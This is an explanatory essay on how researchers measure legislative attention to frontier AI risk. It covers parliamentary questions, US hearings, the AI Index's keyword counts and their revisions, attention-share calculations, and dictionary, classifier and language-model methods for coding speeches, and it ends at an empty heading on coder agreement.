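# Measuring legislative attention to frontier AI risk through questions, hearings and committee records

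## What legislatures record and what attention means

Legislative attention is the share of a legislature's limited time and output that its members devote to a subject, whatever position they take on it. Parliaments and congresses keep detailed written records of their work, and since the early 1990s political scientists have used those records to trace how subjects such as nuclear power and pesticides rise and fall on the agenda. Researchers now do the same for artificial intelligence (AI).

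Legislators can discuss AI at length without mentioning frontier AI risk, so the two need separate measures. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier AI risk means severe harm from them, including loss of human control and help with biological or cyber attacks. Legislative discussion of AI is broader. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), an inventory kept by the world organisation of national parliaments, covered 68 countries by May 2026, with entries on deepfakes in Belgium, children's data in Argentina and the use of AI by public bodies in Australia.

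### Why attention can be counted

The British House of Commons normally sits from Monday to Thursday. According to the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024), oral questions get one hour a day, and each government department takes its turn once every five sitting weeks. The main business ordinarily ends at 10pm on Monday, 7pm on Tuesday and Wednesday and 5pm on Thursday. Because this time is limited, an hour spent on AI leaves members less time for other subjects, such as hospitals.

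Committee time is also limited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), a committee of the US House of Representatives has to decide whether a hearing is the best use of its resources and funds, then find a free room and a date that suits its members. Someone must also find witnesses and brief members, and committees have limited staff. Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman argue in *The Comparative Agendas Project* (2019) that because governments cannot tackle every problem at once, it is worth knowing which ones they take up and which they ignore.

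The constraint affects some records much more than others. Floor time in the Commons is limited, while a British MP can file written questions almost without limit. One more item in the count may therefore reflect a choice to set aside other business, or only a few minutes of an assistant's time.

### The records

A parliamentary question is a formal question from a member to the government, which a minister answers aloud (an oral question) or in print (a written question). UK Parliament's guide *Parliamentary questions* explains that many more MPs want to ask oral questions than the hour allows, so a random draw called the shuffle picks the questioners. MPs submit their questions at least three days ahead, and those picked may ask one follow-up. *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* (Self, 2026) reports that Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP, complained in November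 2026 that only 3 of the last 87 oral questions he had submitted came up.

An oral question therefore uses a rare slot that the member could have given to another subject. The draw also makes any single session a poor guide to what members care about, because even if AI does not come up, several members may have submitted questions on it that were not drawn. Over many sessions this should average out, since a random draw picks AI questions roughly in proportion to the number submitted.

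The Speaker, who chairs the House, can also grant an urgent question, which brings a minister to the chamber the same day, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. A sudden event is likely to show up first in urgent questions. All these exchanges appear in Hansard, the official report of debates, normally by the next morning.

Members do not have to enter a draw to ask a written question. A member submits the text, civil servants draft a reply, and the answer goes into the public record under the minister's name. The government aims to answer 85% of ordinary questions within five working days. Asking a question takes a member very little effort, but the House of Commons Procedure Committee (2026), in *Procedure Committee proposes overhaul of the Written Parliamentary Questions system*, put the average cost to departments of answering one at £219, or £17.7 million for the 80,810 questions that the government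 answered in 2025.

Because written questions take so little effort to submit, their number can change for reasons unrelated to their subjects. The Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), a submission from a charity that studies Parliament, contains the best figures. MPs submitted an average of 296 written questions per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, and 604 in the second half of 2025. The society lists possible causes, including larger staffs, websites that rank MPs by activity, and AI tools that speed up drafting, but could not say how much each contributed.

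If MPs asked 100 questions about AI in one year and 200 in the next, but the total number of questions also doubled, their attention to AI would not have grown. The better measure is therefore attention share, which is the number of records on a subject divided by the total number of records of the same kind in the same period.

Even a share can mislead when a few people produce much of the total. Ten MPs submitted 22% of all written questions in the second half of 2025, so one prolific member with an interest in AI could distort the series. Among members who asked at least one question, Labour MPs, whose party was in government, averaged 34 and the rest averaged 124, so the opposition is also overrepresented.

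Question dates can also mislead, because the Commons processes questions that arrive during a recess in a batch, usually on the last working day before members return. In the summer of 2026 there were almost 6,500 of them, and seven MPs sent more than half. A spike in early September may therefore reflect this batching rather than a response to the news. In November 2026 the government backed a cap on recess questions, which would also create a break in the series.

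Members of some other parliaments can ask fewer written questions than MPs at Westminster. The Hansard Society, drawing on evidence from the researcher Ruxandra Serban, gives limits of four a month in Germany, two a week in Norway and 52 a session in France, against 20 per sitting day through the Commons' electronic system. A German member who asks about AI uses a quarter of the month's allowance, so the question is much stronger evidence of attention than one asked in the Commons.

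A hearing is a committee meeting at which invited witnesses testify and answer members' questions. In the US House, the committee chair generally controls the schedule and agenda, and must normally give a week's public notice of the date, place and subject. The minority party may call its own witnesses (Sachs, *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, 2004) but does not choose the topic. Chairs respond to an issue's prominence, presidential initiatives and the interests of particular members. They also respond to deadlines, so a programme whose legal authority is about to expire often gets a hearing even if concern about it has not grown.

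A hearing's notice appears before the event, but the transcript can take much longer. Committees generally print transcripts and put them online, though no rule requires them to print, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (2006). The lag affects datasets. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Hearings Codebook 19.2*, which documents the main database of US hearings, warns that the latest two years may be incomplete. Those are the years of most interest for a subject that has moved as fast as AI.

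Committee reports, which committees publish on bills or inquiries, come later still. In the US House, a report usually accompanies a bill that the committee has approved, and the chamber's procedural manual, *House Practice*, provides for minority views and a waiting period before the House takes up the bill. Inquiry reports follow a longer process. The Australian Senate set up a committee on the adoption of AI in March 2024, which took submissions, held six public hearings and reported that November. Such a report takes months of staff work, and a majority of the committee has to agree on the text, so there are few of them and each one indicates more attention than a written question. But reports can be long and cover many subjects, and a single sentence on AI in a long report on a spending bill is weak evidence of attention.

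Ordinary members have less control over floor debates than over any other record. In the Commons, the government arranges most of the business, which the Leader of the House announces each Thursday, so debates mainly reflect what the government chose to put before the chamber. The opposition and backbenchers (MPs who hold no senior post) get some time, including a half-hour debate at the end of each day that any backbencher can lead on any topic. A member can also apply for an emergency debate and has three minutes to make the case. Hansard publishes debates as well as oral questions, and the Congressional Record publishes debates in the US Congress.

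### Westminster and Washington

Britain, Canada and many other countries have parliamentary systems, in which the government holds office only while it keeps the legislature's confidence and ministers answer for their work in the chamber. The United States Congress has no equivalent of question time and no written questions (Martin, *Parliamentary Questions and Open Government*). American officials face legislators mainly as witnesses called by committees.

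A British backbencher who worries about loss of control over AI can put that worry on the record in a question on any sitting day, without anyone's agreement. A minority-party member of the US House with the same worry can raise it in a speech or in five minutes of questioning, but cannot schedule a hearing on it. British question counts therefore reflect the interests of individual members, especially those in opposition, while American hearing counts reflect the priorities of a few dozen chairs, which can shift abruptly when party control changes.

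Comparing the number of British questions with the number of American hearings makes little sense. Trends within each country are safer to compare, as are records that both countries have, such as committee hearings, which are called oral evidence sessions at Westminster.

### Attention is not support, understanding, capacity or law

On 5 June 2025 the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform held a hearing on the federal government in the age of AI, at which one member, Eli Crane, said that "the age of AI is here and expansion is absolute and unstoppable". *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) quotes the remark as a sign that AI has entered the work of legislatures. The remark supports that point, but it is not evidence of attention to frontier AI risk, because neither it nor the hearing's title concerns severe harm from the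 most capable models. A witness at the same hearing could still have raised such harm, so whether the hearing counts depends on the unit being counted, which could be a word, a speech, a question, a sitting, a hearing or a witness.

Crane's remark is not a call for regulation either. Members may call a hearing on AI to attack proposed rules, and an hour spent that way is as much attention as an hour spent drafting them. Attention can therefore rise while a legislature becomes more hostile to regulation.

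A precise question about how developers test their models does not necessarily show that the member understands the subject, because an assistant, a campaign group or a chatbot may have written it. Martin describes members who act as brokers for interest groups, and the Procedure Committee worried in 2026 that staff and third parties were weakening MPs' personal responsibility for their questions. The questions still have some value as a measure of attention, since somebody chose to ask about AI in the member's name.

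Oversight capacity is the staff, expertise, money and legal powers that a legislature or its agencies can use to check AI developers. Hearings use this capacity but do not by themselves add to it. In February 2025, an Australian parliamentary committee that had studied the government's own use of AI recommended a permanent committee to oversee the technology. The inquiry and its report count as attention, but capacity would grow only if parliament set up the new committee and staffed it with people who knew the subject.

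Law is the outcome that most readers care about, and it can lag far behind legislative attention. Bar-Siman-Tov reports that members of the US Congress introduced 221 bills on AI in 2024 and that few became law. Many of the AI laws that do pass deal with matters such as deepfakes. These would not count as safety legislation, meaning enacted law that places duties on developers of frontier AI because of severe risks.

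### Two research traditions

*The Roles and Function of Parliamentary Questions* (Rozenberg and Martin, 2012) collects studies that treat questions as a source of information for the chamber and a tool of oversight. Its concluding essay, *Questioning Parliamentary Questions*, proposes questions as a basic unit for comparing both individual legislators and whole legislatures. Research on defence suggests that counts of AI questions may not be comparable across countries. In *Not Only a Battleground*, Rozenberg, Chopin and colleagues compared oral questions on defence in four lower houses and found a different use in each: party conflict in Germany, dissent within parties in Britain, reward for policy expertise in Spain and local issues in France. AI questions may not follow the same pattern, but if they do, ten French questions might concern a data centre in the member's district while ten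 German ones attacked the government.

Researchers in the other tradition code everything a government does by topic. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the method for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, coding more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings. They read only the title or abstract of each item, noted the date and a few other facts, and found that students could learn to do this quickly and accurately. They then asked the US National Science Foundation to fund a database of every congressional hearing since 1947. The foundation rejected the proposal as impossible, but the database now exists. The network that grew out of it, the Comparative Agendas Project, had comparable data for more than a dozen countries by 2019.

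The Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook* has 21 major topics and 220 subtopics, and in the American hearings data each hearing gets exactly one code. Bevan, in *Gone Fishing*, led the work on a common version because national teams' categories had drifted apart. The codes record the issue but not the position taken on it. Baumgartner and colleagues explain this choice with the example of a bill that sets a minimum wage, which looks left-wing until one learns that it replaces a higher one. The codes also leave out framing, because judging how a speaker defines an issue takes close knowledge of the context. That omission matters for frontier AI risk, which is partly a matter of framing. Hearings on the same model can treat it as a product to promote or as a danger.

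Other researchers have extended the scheme. *QuestionTimeIssue v.1* (Poljak and Mertens) uses it to measure the share of question time given to each issue in Australia, Belgium, Canada, Croatia and the United Kingdom. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) builds a language-model classifier that applies it to the debates of 28 European parliaments. The codebook still has no category for AI, however. The nearest is subtopic 1709, Computers, which covers the computer industry, internet regulation and computer security. A hearing on AI and copyright would probably go under copyright and one on AI weapons under defence, so a researcher who pulled every record under 1709 would collect a good deal about the internet and miss much of the discussion of AI. Most people who want to measure attention to AI have therefore gone back to the simpler method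 of searching the records for keywords.

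## Counting mentions of AI across countries

The best-known of these keyword counts comes from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The index ranks countries by how often AI is mentioned in their legislatures. The method is simple, but the totals have changed greatly from one edition to the next.

### How the count works

For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), researchers searched the website of each congress or parliament, usually the section with minutes or the official report of debates, for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. They covered 75 areas, which they describe as 73 countries plus Hong Kong and Macao, although the list also includes territories such as Bermuda and the Isle of Man. Each legislative session in which the phrase appears counts once, so a full day's debate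 on AI counts the same as a single sentence about AI in a debate on fisheries.

Legislative mentions of AI rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, which was more than nine times the 2016 total. Spain had the most mentions in 2024 with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. AI was mentioned at least once that year in 57 of the 75 areas.

The chapter does not define a session. A session of the US Congress lasts about a year, and the Swiss parliament meets in four sessions of about three weeks each, but neither meaning fits Spain's 314 mentions in 2024. A day's sitting of the main chamber doesn't fit either, because 2024 had only 262 weekdays. The Spanish figure must therefore include committee meetings, or several records for the same day. A parliament that publishes a separate transcript for each committee can then add several mentions in a day, while one that publishes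 only main-chamber debates can add at most one.

### Revisions between editions

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* included McKinsey Global Institute figures on mentions of AI and machine learning in the legislatures of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada from 2011 to 2020. In 2020 mentions rose in the US Congress and the UK Parliament and fell in the Canadian Parliament. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* counted only mentions of "artificial intelligence" and covered 25 countries from 2016 onwards. The 2023 edition covered 81 countries, and the 2024 edition covered 80.

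| Edition | Areas | Total for the latest year | Total for the year before | UK since 2016 | Spain since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25 | 1,323 (2021) | not given | 939 | 559 |
| 2023 | 81 | 1,340 (2022) | 1,547 (2021) | 1,092 | 832 |
| 2024 | 80 | 2,175 (2023) | 1,247 (2022) | 1,490 | 886 |
| 2025 | 75 | 1,889 (2024) | 1,557 (2023) | 710 | 1,200 |

The UK's cumulative total fell between editions, which is possible only if someone recounted the earlier years. The total was 1,092 mentions for 2016–22 in the 2023 edition and 1,490 for 2016–23 in the next, but only 710 for 2016–24 in the 2025 edition. Since the UK was not among the top three countries in 2024, it had at most 123 mentions that year. Its revised total for 2016–23 must therefore be between 587 and 710, less than half the old figure. The US total also fell, from 868 for 2016–23 to less than Ireland's third-place total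 of 659 for 2016–24.

Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Index, the worldwide total of mentions for 2023 dropped 28%, from 2,175 to 1,557. Other figures in the index changed much less. For example, the number of AI bills proposed in the US Congress in 2023 went from 181 to 171. Bar-Siman-Tov's figure of 221 such bills for 2024 matches the 2025 edition, so it comes from a more stable series than the mention counts.

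In a footnote to the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI says that it "slightly adjusted" its method, with "minor differences" from earlier totals, and that it counts each session only once. The appendix to the 2024 edition describes the same keyword search on the same kind of websites but doesn't include that rule. The 2025 edition also dropped Angola, Bhutan, Cabo Verde, The Gambia, Israel and Samoa, but these six can't explain much of the 618-mention fall in the 2023 total. They were among the areas added when the count expanded from 25 countries to 81, and that expansion raised the 2021 total by only 224, even though it included Hong Kong, which had 478 mentions over 2016–22.

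That leaves the session rule as the likely cause. Before 2025 the researchers may have counted the results that each parliament's search tool returned. One tool might return a result for each speech and another for each day's transcript, so a rule of one per session would sharply reduce the first count and leave the second unchanged. This is a guess, though. In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI describes a chart as showing the number of proceedings that contain mentions, which suggests that the aim was always to count documents.

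The change halved one country's record, so "minor" is the wrong word for it. It also affects other parts of the chapter, including the chart that compares mentions with laws passed, where the UK is now much further left than it would have been under the old count.

The 2024 and 2025 editions use different counting rules, so their figures can't be compared directly. In the 2024 edition, the UK led the world in 2023 with 405 mentions, ahead of the United States with 240 and Australia with 227. Australia's lower count of 123 a year later does not show that interest collapsed, because it was counted differently. The old figures are also still cited. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, a paper from December 2025, reports that mentions nearly doubled from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, although Stanford HAI had replaced the second number months earlier.

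### How much one country can move the total

The recount did not change Spain's totals. The 2022 edition gave Spain 559 mentions for 2016–21. Adding the 273 that the researchers found for 2022 gives 832, the running total in the 2023 edition. Adding the 314 for 2024 to the 886 in the 2024 edition gives 1,200, the total in the 2025 edition. Perhaps the Spanish search tool had always returned one result per session. Or perhaps the researchers recounted only some countries, in which case the 2025 ranking mixes two counting units and Spain's first place is partly a result of that. The footnote and appendix do not show which explanation is correct.

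The same subtraction gives Spain only 54 mentions in 2023, compared with 273 in 2022 and 314 in 2024. A dip is unsurprising, because the prime minister dissolved parliament at the end of May 2023 for a July election and a new government took office only in November, which left members few ordinary sittings that year.

If the figure of 54 mentions for Spain in 2023 is right, Spain accounted for 260 of the worldwide rise of 332 in 2024. Mentions in the other 74 areas rose from 1,503 to 1,575, or about 5%, compared with 21.3% when Spain is included. The calculation assumes that the 2024 edition did not revise Spain's earlier years. That edition did revise some country's figures, because the total for 2022 fell by 93. Wholesale revision seems unlikely, though, since the British and American running totals each came within ten of what simple addition predicts. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*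 (2025), a web summary of the chapter, has the heading "Across the world, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings keep rising", but a good part of the latest rise may have come from Spain's parliament resuming work.

The long-run increase in mentions is much more reliable than the country rankings or the year-to-year changes. Every edition with a multi-country count shows mentions growing several times over since 2016. They grew 7.7 times by 2021 in the 25-country count and more than ninefold by 2024 in the latest one. No change to the counting rules or the list of countries comes close to cancelling out that growth.

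The cross-national count stops at 2024, so it provides no evidence on how legislatures reacted to anything in 2025 or 2026. No later edition has corrected or extended it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on mentions in legislative proceedings around the world. Its policy chapter instead has a section on US congressional hearings, where the number of AI-related witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025.

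### Why the parliaments are hard to compare

Even with a consistent counting rule, totals would differ widely between countries for reasons unrelated to interest in AI. The most obvious reason is the number of sitting days. A parliament that meets on 150 days a year has more chances to mention AI than one that meets on 60, and elections and long summer breaks can remove several months from a year, as in Spain.

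Transcripts vary even more. China's National People's Congress does not publish full proceedings, so the researchers searched only the premier's annual report on the work of the government. China can therefore add no more than one mention a year however much its legislators discuss AI. The links in the appendix to the 2025 edition lead to quite different kinds of record:

- For Malta, the link leads to a database of parliamentary questions.
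- For Denmark, it leads to the same website that the researchers used to find Danish laws.
- For the Czech Republic, it leads to the Senate, the smaller of the two chambers.
- For Belgium, it leads to the parliament of the Brussels region and not to the federal one.

If the researchers searched only the linked sites, the Belgian figure does not cover Belgium's national legislators. According to the 2024 appendix, some databases allowed searches by title only, and in those cases the team used the website's general search function instead.

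The choice of record matters just as much within one country. The 2022 edition also included a second American series, in which the data company Bloomberg Government counted mentions in bills, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports. That series had 506 mentions for 2019 and 2020 alone, while the cross-national series in the same edition had 422 for the United States over six years.

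The researchers tried to cover every country but could not find a public database for each one. The 2025 list omits Austria, Argentina, Chile and Indonesia, as well as the European Parliament, which passed the EU's AI Act in 2024. A parliament's absence from the list means that the researchers did not count its mentions of AI, but a reader could easily mistake the absence for silence on the subject.

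Grammar affects the count. In Spanish, "inteligencia artificial" keeps the same form whatever its role in a sentence, but in Polish, "sztuczna inteligencja" can become "sztucznej inteligencji" or "sztuczną inteligencję". A search for the exact dictionary form therefore misses many uses unless the website's search tool recognises the endings. Some tools do and others don't, and Stanford HAI does not report which.

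The second is abbreviation. Many English speakers now just say "AI", and a member can discuss ChatGPT, chatbots or deepfakes at length without saying "artificial intelligence". The search would miss Eli Crane's remark because he used only the abbreviation, and it would count that hearing only if someone else used the full phrase or it appeared in the hearing's title. As the abbreviation becomes more common, the search probably finds a smaller share of the sessions in which members discuss AI, so the count may understate recent growth.

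### Attention share

Using attention share instead of raw counts removes part of the problem. If *A* of a parliament's *N* sittings in a year mention AI, the share is

$$s = \frac{A}{N}$$

The formula works equally well for speeches. Consider two invented parliaments, Arvia and Belmora.

| | Arvia | Belmora |
|---|---|---|
| All sittings in the year | 240 | 80 |
| Sittings that mention AI | 120 | 60 |
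| Share of sittings | 50% | 75% |
| All speeches in the year | 48,000 | 8,000 |
| Speeches that mention AI | 2,400 | 160 |
| Share of speeches | 5% | 2% |

Arvia has twice as many sittings that mention AI as Belmora, so it would rank well above Belmora in the AI Index. But AI comes up in three out of four of Belmora's sittings and only half of Arvia's, so Belmora would rank higher by share of sittings.

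Counting speeches reverses the ranking again. In Belmora, AI comes up on most sitting days, but in fewer than three speeches per sitting in which it is mentioned, compared with about twenty in Arvia. If attention means a share of limited time, the share of speeches is the closer measure, and Arvia's parliament is the more attentive. A count of words or minutes would be closer still, since speeches vary in length.

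The share of sittings that mention AI also depends on how long the sittings are. If each speech has a 1% chance of mentioning AI, independently of the others, a sitting with *n* speeches contains at least one mention with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for 20 speeches and 87% for 200. Two parliaments with sittings of these lengths would differ almost fivefold on this measure even if their members were equally interested in AI.

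The measure also flattens out once a subject becomes common. If the chance that a speech mentions AI doubles to 2%, the share of long sittings with a mention rises only from 87% to 98%. Counting at most one mention per session is therefore least sensitive to changes in attention in large legislatures with many speeches, where AI comes up nearly every day. This may partly explain why Britain fell so far down the ranking.

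The AI Index reports the number of mentions of AI but not the total number of sittings or speeches, so readers cannot calculate shares from it. Collecting these totals from each parliament would take a few days for a handful of countries with good archives, and would be more useful than raw counts from another thirty countries.

### Counting actions instead of words

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker, which covers 68 countries, avoids most of these problems because it records what parliaments do about AI, such as taking up a bill or opening an inquiry, and not passing remarks. The length of sittings, the grammar of the language and the quality of the search tool therefore matter much less. Each entry also has a subject. The tracker includes Argentina, which the AI Index count leaves out, and Belgium, for which the AI Index may have searched a regional parliament.

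The tracker lists only actions that its compilers notice and decide to include, so the list can grow because they learned of more actions as well as because parliaments took more. A parliament whose members raise AI every week but have not yet started anything formal may not appear. The number of entries is also a poor measure of activity, since a six-month inquiry and a minor motion can each be one entry. Nobody publishes a comparable list of each parliament's actions on every other subject, so there is no natural denominator for calculating AI's share of the total.

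The tracker is better for checking whether a particular parliament has taken up AI and on what topic, while the AI Index is better for dating the growth of general interest, at least up to 2024. The counts of 57 areas with a mention in 2024 and 68 countries on the tracker measure different things, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

### What the phrase picks up

None of these counts separates frontier AI risk from other AI topics. Stanford HAI's examples of mentions from 2022 show what can be counted. In Zambia, the minister Collins Nzovu told the National Assembly about a seasonal weather forecasting system that uses AI. Gustavo Fruet, a Brazilian deputy, mentioned AI while presenting a bill on working from home for parents of young children. Ed Husic, an Australian minister, listed it among technologies in which the country could build industry. In Japan, Kohei Otsuka wanted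 the constitution to protect people from scoring and manipulative online advertising, and in Britain, Angela Eagle asked whether automation in financial services might build in discrimination.

The last two speakers were worried about harm, but neither was talking about frontier AI risk. The researchers picked these five examples for geographic variety, and all date from the year before most politicians had used a chatbot, so they don't show how common talk of severe risk is today. They do show that the search does not distinguish such talk from other mentions of AI.

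For the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI graded each law that contained the phrase by how far it was about AI. Two people read each law, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 28 laws passed in 2023, they graded only two as highly relevant and 18 as moderately relevant. The rest mentioned AI in passing. Stanford HAI did not grade the mentions in proceedings, where passing remarks are presumably at least as common.

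The total of 1,889 could therefore stay the same while attention to frontier AI risk rose or fell a great deal. If members who already discuss AI in schools begin to discuss loss of control in the same sittings, the count does not change, because it already includes those sittings. The tracker's headline number has a similar limitation, since a country whose only action concerned deepfakes counts towards the 68 just as much as one that held an inquiry into the most capable models.

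## Separating frontier AI risk from other talk about AI

To count speeches about frontier AI risk, researchers have to sort texts by topic. They collect the transcripts, split them into units, and select the texts that might be relevant. They then classify each selected text, check a sample against human coding, and add up the results by month or year, which leaves out any text missed at an earlier step.

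### Collecting and splitting transcripts

Collecting hearing transcripts and splitting them by speaker is difficult. For *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) collected transcripts of 16,130 US committee hearings and split them into 3.3 million utterances, each consisting of one person's uninterrupted words. Transcripts came out between two months and two years after the hearing. They gave each speaker's name before the words, but committees wrote names in different ways, so the program that split the transcripts sometimes missed a change of speaker.

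The researchers checked 5,000 utterances by hand and found that the program had split 302 wrongly, including 226 cases where it had joined separate utterances. The errors ranged from 4 in 500 for the 2011–12 Congress to 77 in 500 for the 2021–22 Congress. When utterances are joined, a witness's warning about AI can be credited to the member who asked the question. Joined utterances also inflate the share that mention AI, as long sittings do.

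The choice of unit matters just as much when the text is split perfectly, because members mix subjects within a speech. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Baroness Cass shared another peer's concern about chatbots and children's well-being, then said she was even more worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Her contribution counts as one speech on frontier AI risk if the unit is the speech, but only some of its sentences count if the unit is the sentence.

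Whole meetings are harder to classify because they can cover several kinds of concern about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Min, describes a roundtable at which House members raised leaks of government data, pornographic deepfakes and military AI that might refuse to attack, as well as fears of destruction. A single yes or no on whether that meeting was about frontier AI risk would be wrong either way. The blogger thezvi writes in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the talk at a June 2025 House hearing was about beating authoritarian rivals, but Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes a member at the same hearing asking about loss of control over superintelligent systems.

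### Dictionaries

A dictionary is a fixed list of words whose presence in a text marks it as being about a subject. The method takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it and see why it flagged a text.

Dictionaries work best as a first filter. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied what members of 33 national parliaments said about AI and work between 2023 and April 2026. They started with 1,514,950 speeches and used multilingual dictionaries on AI, automation and algorithms to select 19,411. A language model then classified 5,317 of those as concerning work. Chueri and Törnberg made the dictionaries broad because a later step can remove irrelevant texts but cannot recover missed ones.

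A keyword dictionary for frontier AI risk would quickly run into problems. Suppose it contains "existential", "safety", "control" and "superintelligence", and flags any speech that mentions AI and uses one of these words. The first four remarks below are invented.

| Remark | Dictionary | Is it about frontier AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is an existential threat to our local newspapers." | Flags it | No, the harm is commercial |
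| "We need AI safety rules to protect children from chatbots." | Flags it | No, the subject is child protection |
| "The minister should tighten export controls on AI chips." | Flags it | Only if the member's reason is severe harm from the models |
| "Superintelligence is science fiction, and AI policy should ignore it." | Flags it | Yes, although the member dismisses the risk |
| Some people were "quite concerned about the possibilities for AI systems to cause severe harm". | Misses it | Yes |

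The last remark is real and comes from the road map on AI legislation that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, issued in May 2024. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that this was the only place where the road map and its associated material touched on existential risk. A search for "existential" or "catastrophic" would have missed it.

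Adding "severe harm" to the list would catch the road map, but it would also catch many speeches about self-driving cars. Replacing "safety" with "AI safety" would not help either. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains that many writers use the phrase mainly for catastrophic harm from future systems, while others use it for any harm that AI might do.

A remark that dismisses superintelligence still counts as attention, but researchers who also want to know the speaker's position should code it separately. *Why They Disagree* (2025) recorded both topic and position for arguments about AI from podcast-style conversations. One speaker said that current risks came from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from systems being too capable. A language model filed the remark under two topics, as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

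### How one study selected hearings

*A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a full procedure for choosing hearings on a subject. The goal was to find US congressional hearings from 2005 to 2023 on abortion and genetically modified organisms (GMOs).

1. They started with a seed keyword for each issue, such as "abortion", and kept every hearing in which it appeared at least three times.
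2. They ran two keyword-extraction programs on the statements in the hearings to find other words that people used when discussing the issue, and added these to the list.
3. They kept the hearings in which the words on the longer list appeared more than ten times in total.
4. They gave GPT-4, a language model, the first 3,000 words spoken at each remaining hearing and asked whether the hearing was primarily about the issue.

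This left 14 hearings on GMOs, with 2,810 statements, and 26 on abortion, with 7,363. The procedure is easy to follow, and its last step removes hearings that use the right words only in passing. The researchers did not report how many relevant hearings the procedure missed or how many of the final 40 were off topic.

Counting keywords and giving GPT-4 the first 3,000 words of each hearing would work less well for frontier AI risk than for GMOs. Almost everyone who discusses GMOs says "GMO" or "genetically modified", but loss of control over AI has no equivalent standard term. Keyword totals also favour long hearings. At 150 words a minute, 3,000 words is about 20 minutes, which at many hearings would cover little beyond the opening statements. If the chair opened with competition against China and members raised loss of control an hour later, the text given to GPT-4 would not include that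 exchange.

A hearing like that also fails the test GPT-4 was asked to apply, because it isn't primarily about frontier AI risk. The rule makes sense for studying what committees set out to discuss, but measuring how much time members spent on the risk would require classifying individual statements instead.

### Topic models

A topic model takes in a collection of texts, with no categories decided beforehand, and returns groups of words that tend to occur together. The researcher then reads some of the texts and names each group. One group might contain "chip", "China" and "export", and another "child", "image" and "platform".

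Topic models group documents by shared vocabulary, which may not match the subject the researcher cares about. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) ran a topic model on news articles that all contained both an AI term and a risk term, and the author still had to check which of the 18 resulting topics were about AI risk. The author reviewed 20 articles for each topic and kept the topic if at least five discussed AI risk in substance, so up to 15 of the 20 could be irrelevant.

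That may be adequate for a study of share prices, but it is far too loose for counting speeches. Frontier AI risk also comes up so rarely that a topic model may scatter it across topics on China, regulation and defence instead of grouping it separately. Adding a new year of transcripts and rerunning the model can change the groups, which breaks the series. Topic models are more useful before the counting starts, for finding words to include in a dictionary.

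### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a program that learns from texts people have already labelled, then assigns each new text a category, usually with a confidence score. It can pick up combinations of words, so with enough examples it could distinguish texts about AI's threat to newspapers from texts about its threat to humanity.

The difficulty is getting enough labelled examples. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, who sorted European debates by policy topic, avoided the cost of hand labelling by having GPT-4o label 34,800 speeches for about $100. They then trained a smaller model on those labels and ran it on more than 8 million speeches. The smaller model did badly on public lands, a rare topic with very few training examples. To fix this, they searched for terms such as "national park" and "forest fire", had GPT-4o label the results, and added 779 examples. The topic's F1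 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed texts and false alarms, rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

Frontier AI risk is almost certainly rarer in those debates than public lands, so a classifier for it would also need extra training examples from a keyword search. The classifier can then learn mainly the phrasings that the keywords found. If nobody searched for "severe harm", for example, the classifier may not recognise that phrase.

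The rarity of relevant speeches causes a second problem for any coder. Suppose a parliament's archive holds a million speeches, of which 1,000 concern frontier AI risk. A classifier that finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would return 900 correct speeches and 9,990 wrong ones. If a dictionary first narrows the archive to 20,000 candidates, 900 of them relevant, the same classifier would return 810 correct speeches and 191 wrong ones. The dictionary loses some relevant speeches but reduces the share of wrong results from about 92% to 19%.

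### Language models

A large language model can label a text by following written instructions, without labelled examples, and can return the passage that supports the label on request. A researcher can instruct it to count export controls only when the speaker's reason is severe harm, which is difficult to express in a word list.

Chueri and Törnberg gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each candidate speech in its original language. They withheld the speaker's party and whether that party was in government, so that the model could not rely on assumptions about either. The model's judgment of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a human coder's label for 97.8% of 538 speeches. On 190 speeches that the researchers chose for their difficulty, the figure was 85.8%.

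*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) compared several kinds of program at identifying how news stories frame their subject. The language models beat trained classifiers, which beat a method that used only word counts. But the open-source language models produced many false positives, and even Claude, the best performer, agreed with the reference labels about as well as human coders had in their first round of work.

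The language model used for coding can also change from one year to the next. Chueri and Törnberg coded all their speeches over two days in July 2026 with a single model, so their series avoids this problem. Anyone who extends a series with a newer model should also use it to recode the earlier years.

### How well do coders agree?

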